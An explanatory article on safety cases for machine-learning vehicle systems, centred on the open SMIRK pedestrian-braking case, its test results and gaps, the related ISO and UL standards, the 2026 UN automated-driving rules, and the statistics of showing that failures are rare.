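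### A braking system with a public safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians. They believe it is the first fully open safety case of its kind. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car.

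The simulated car's radar first detects an object. If the car would hit the object within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training images, and a set of rules rejects impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes at full force only if the detection passes both checks.

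The case covers a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. Although these conditions are very easy, the case is long because the team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method has six stages and calls for 34 items, from requirements to test logs. As *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, AMLAS is for models that learn from labelled data before release, not for models that keep learning on the road.

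| AMLAS stage | What the developer must show | SMIRK's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which hazards the model must help prevent, and where | Two hazards and a description of the road |
| 2. Requirements | That the model's targets follow from the hazards | Numerical targets and a formal review |
| 3. Data | That the images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians and 100 with other shapes |
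| 4. Learning | That the choice of model and its training were suitable | A development log and tests on two new pedestrian figures |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its targets in an independent test | 208,884 images with three more figures |
| 6. Deployment | That the model works inside the whole system | 38 simulated drives, each repeated with small changes |

### From two hazards to a set of percentages

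SMIRK can fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it can brake when there is no pedestrian, which its developers call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do nothing about a sudden unwanted stop. The main requirement is therefore that SMIRK brakes if and only if the car is about to hit a pedestrian.

The team then set targets for the model. It may miss pedestrians within 50 m in at most 7% of images, and it may make at most one false detection within 80 m per 1,000 images. In 99% of sequences of five successive images, it must miss a pedestrian within 80 m no more than once. The sequence target is the closest to driving conditions because five images cover half a second.

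Borg and colleagues adapted these percentages largely from earlier research and checked that they were feasible. In the safety case, they do not derive the percentages from a tolerable number of injuries, so a reader who accepts every test result can still doubt that 7% is the right limit.

### Eight simulated people

The simulator offered eight suitable human figures, and the team recorded each in 616 scenes with different speeds, directions and distances. They used three figures for training, two for internal tests and three (a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker) for the final verification, so the model was never tested on figures it had trained on. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model led the verification.

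The examples of things that aren't pedestrians are much weaker. A camera on a real street also films statues, posters and post boxes, but a simulated road contains only what someone puts there, so the model learned from empty scenes and a few cylinders. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this as a major limitation of simulated data.

### The check that rejected a road worker

The network that checks for unfamiliar objects is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It learned from the training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and others badly. If the difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds a limit, SMIRK rejects the object and doesn't brake.

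SMIRK needs this check because the detector alone made too many false detections. On the verification images, the results were:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirements, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

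The check solved the problem of false detections, but it increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most difficult group, but 92% of the additional misses in their results were images of the road worker. The detector alone missed him in fewer than 0.1% of his images, while SMIRK with the check missed him in 3.8%. The pedestrians in the training data all wore casual or office clothes, so his work clothes were probably too unfamiliar to pass the check.

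The check runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but cannot catch pedestrians the detector missed. If the check rejects the road worker in even one image, SMIRK treats him as an anomaly for the rest of the approach. This is tolerable only because a driver is supposed to be watching the road.

The developers gave the autoencoder only the part of the image around the object. With the whole image, it showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but the object had too little effect on the result. Even with this smaller area, the autoencoder was unreliable at close range, so SMIRK doesn't use it within 10 m.

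### What the SMIRK case leaves in doubt

In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 drives with pedestrians, which the team chose from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which left almost no time to slow down. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes in the remaining 13 drives.

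Borg and colleagues conclude that the model meets all its requirements, but the sequence results don't support that. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the test report allows 3%. The measured rate was 2.3%, so SMIRK fails the requirement as written. The paper doesn't explain the different limits, which may be a simple slip.

With the check switched on, the model also missed people partly outside the image in 22% of images. None of the scenes includes a parked van, so the safety case provides no evidence about someone stepping out from behind one. All the pedestrians gave the same radar signal, and all the shapes shared a simpler one, which may have made the two easier to tell apart than on a real road. The team expects that the data and deployment stages would change most for a real car.

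### Why the car missed the pedestrian

Different road-vehicle standards cover different causes of a missed pedestrian. If a car hits a worker wearing reflective strips because a broken camera or a programming fault kept it from detecting them, the failure falls under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety. ISO 26262 requires developers to rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily a driver could control it. More serious hazards require stricter development and testing.

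A detector may fail to recognise people in reflective strips even when the camera and software work as designed. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that occurs without a fault. It was a draft when the SMIRK team used it and became a full standard in 2022. Developers must look for conditions that trigger a misreading, such as reflective clothing or a low sun, and change the system if the risk is too high. They must also search for conditions that nobody has thought of and estimate the remaining risk. The standard covers foreseeable misuse by drivers but excludes deliberate attacks.

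ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both standards to machine learning. For the worker in reflective strips, its focus is whether the developer specified that the training and test data should include people in work clothes, checked that the data did, and looked for such errors after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish sooner than a full standard.

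UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It contains long lists of topics that developers must address or, in many cases, justify leaving out, so a developer couldn't omit road workers just because they were missing from the data. It also requires an independent assessment.

If someone had put an adversarial patch on the worker's jacket, ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, would cover the problem. It requires developers to identify possible attacks, estimate how feasible and harmful each one is, and decide how to deal with it. The standard doesn't prescribe a test with printed patches, so a developer who thinks only of hacked networks could overlook them.

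None of these standards sets a maximum rate for missed pedestrians or misread red lights. The developer has to propose a limit and defend it.

### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It adopted two nearly identical sets because countries belong to different agreements. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists one set as UN Regulation No. 185. That set falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Korea Herald.

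The other set of rules is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The United States, Canada and China voted for it under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition. They still have to put it into their national rules.

Sources differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date roughly a month after the vote, while an official of the working party responsible for the rules told AFP that he expected January 2027. The later date fits better with the 1958 agreement, which gives members six months to object to a new regulation.

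Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Their evidence must come from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and auditors must examine how the company manages safety. The cars must record safety data, and manufacturers must monitor and report how the cars perform after launch. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.

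According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said they rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise describes a draft without a single performance measure. This approach suits a task as varied as driving, since a manufacturer could design a car to pass a fixed test. But two authorities could judge the same safety case differently, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient authority's approval would also count in the other country.

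Guidance on what counts as good evidence was still a draft when the forum voted. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it for a meeting that September. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive proof that the technology works. The rules also exclude systems that only assist a driver, such as Tesla's FSD in private cars.

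### How many red lights are enough

A safety case may claim that a failure is very rare, and it takes a great deal of testing to support that. If a car misses a red light with probability $p$ at each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the probability of $n$ encounters without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

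To show that a car misses fewer than one red light in 10 million, a tester needs about 30 million encounters without a miss. One miss raises that to about 47 million.

On a test track with one approach a minute, 30 million red-light encounters would take 57 years. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at two million miles a week. A fleet driving that much would take 15 weeks, assuming one red light per mile.

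The company also has to detect every miss, which is difficult because the software doesn't flag the lights it misreads. If the company finds only half of the misses, recording none in 30 million encounters supports an upper limit of one miss in 5 million encounters rather than one in 10 million.

Software updates weaken the result further. If the fleet receives a new version every five weeks, each version is tested on only 10 million red lights, enough to support a limit of about one in 3.3 million. A developer can argue that an update didn't affect how the cars read traffic lights, so the earlier results still apply. But such arguments need evidence too, because Waymo's school-bus fault arose when a new prediction method changed the effect of an old rule.

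Encounters aren't independent either, because a fleet passes the same junctions again and again in similar conditions. Statisticians sometimes correct for this with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of encounters at each junction and $\rho$ measures how closely their results are related, from 0 to 1. With 10,000 encounters at each junction and a $\rho$ of only 0.01, 30 million encounters count as about 300,000. The limit then rises from one in 10 million to about one in 100,000. This is a rough correction when there are no failures at all, since nobody can estimate $\rho$ from a record without misses.

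A low overall failure rate can also hide a dangerous condition. If one encounter in a thousand happens in dense fog, 30 million encounters without a failure include only 30,000 in fog. That supports an upper limit of only one failure in 10,000 foggy encounters. If the fleet never drives in snow, its record provides no evidence about how it would perform there.

SMIRK's 208,884 verification images include pedestrian images from 1,848 scenes, but these show only three people. The sample size for estimating how often the model would fail to recognise a new person is therefore only three. Even if all three count as successes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 63%.

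### Arguing for a conclusion

Some safety engineers think safety cases encourage the wrong attitude. Nancy Leveson of MIT, one of the best-known critics, argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

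The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards. A developer whose robotaxis have driven for years without a serious crash could easily make the same assumption.

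Secrecy makes bias harder to correct. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were very reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability, even for software that ran only in a simulator. The project had to hide who had contributed what. A company that sells cars has more to lose, and it may also want to keep its methods from competitors. Companies have published outlines of their safety cases, but outsiders can't check the conclusions without the test results.

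Advocates reply that every decision to release a car rests on an argument, and that writing the argument down makes it easier to criticize. SMIRK supports this point, because anyone can compare its requirement of 1% with the 3% in its test report, or work out from the published tables which pedestrian the check rejected. Advocates also recommend safeguards against bias. UL 4600 requires independent assessors. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a method called Assurance 2.0, want developers to record and answer "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false.

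These safeguards only partly make up for the public being unable to read the safety case. An assessor who sees everything may still approve a weak argument, especially if the developer pays for the assessment and sets the deadline.

### When a recall remedy is in doubt

A developer also has to revise its safety case when events contradict it. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars wait for stopped school buses, based on a set of simulations that its updated software passed. If violations continue after the update, as they did after Waymo's recall 25E084, the company should stop relying on that claim at once, before investigators finish.

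The company then has to find out which part of the argument failed. The simulations may have lacked a situation that occurs on real streets, or a remote assistant may have given the car a wrong answer. More simulations might help with the first problem, but the second requires a change in how the car uses remote advice. The company should also check other claims that depend on the same simulations. If the simulations missed a fault with school buses, they may also have missed one with closed lanes.

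In the meantime, the company can restrict the cars, for example by keeping them away from schools when buses are running. To lift the restriction, it needs evidence from real encounters between stopped buses and cars running the latest software. If the cars waited correctly in 3,000 such encounters, and these were chosen without regard to the outcome and were reasonably independent, the company could claim fewer than one violation per 1,000 encounters.

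Borg and colleagues suggest that future work use SMIRK to study dynamic safety cases, which developers update as a system changes. UL 4600 already requires something similar in safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. If a company claims at most one violation in 10,000 school-bus encounters, two violations in the first 1,000 would be a strong warning, because the chance of two or more at the claimed rate is only about 0.5%. The company should decide in advance how many violations would lead it to withdraw the claim, because it will be tempted to explain them away once they have happened.
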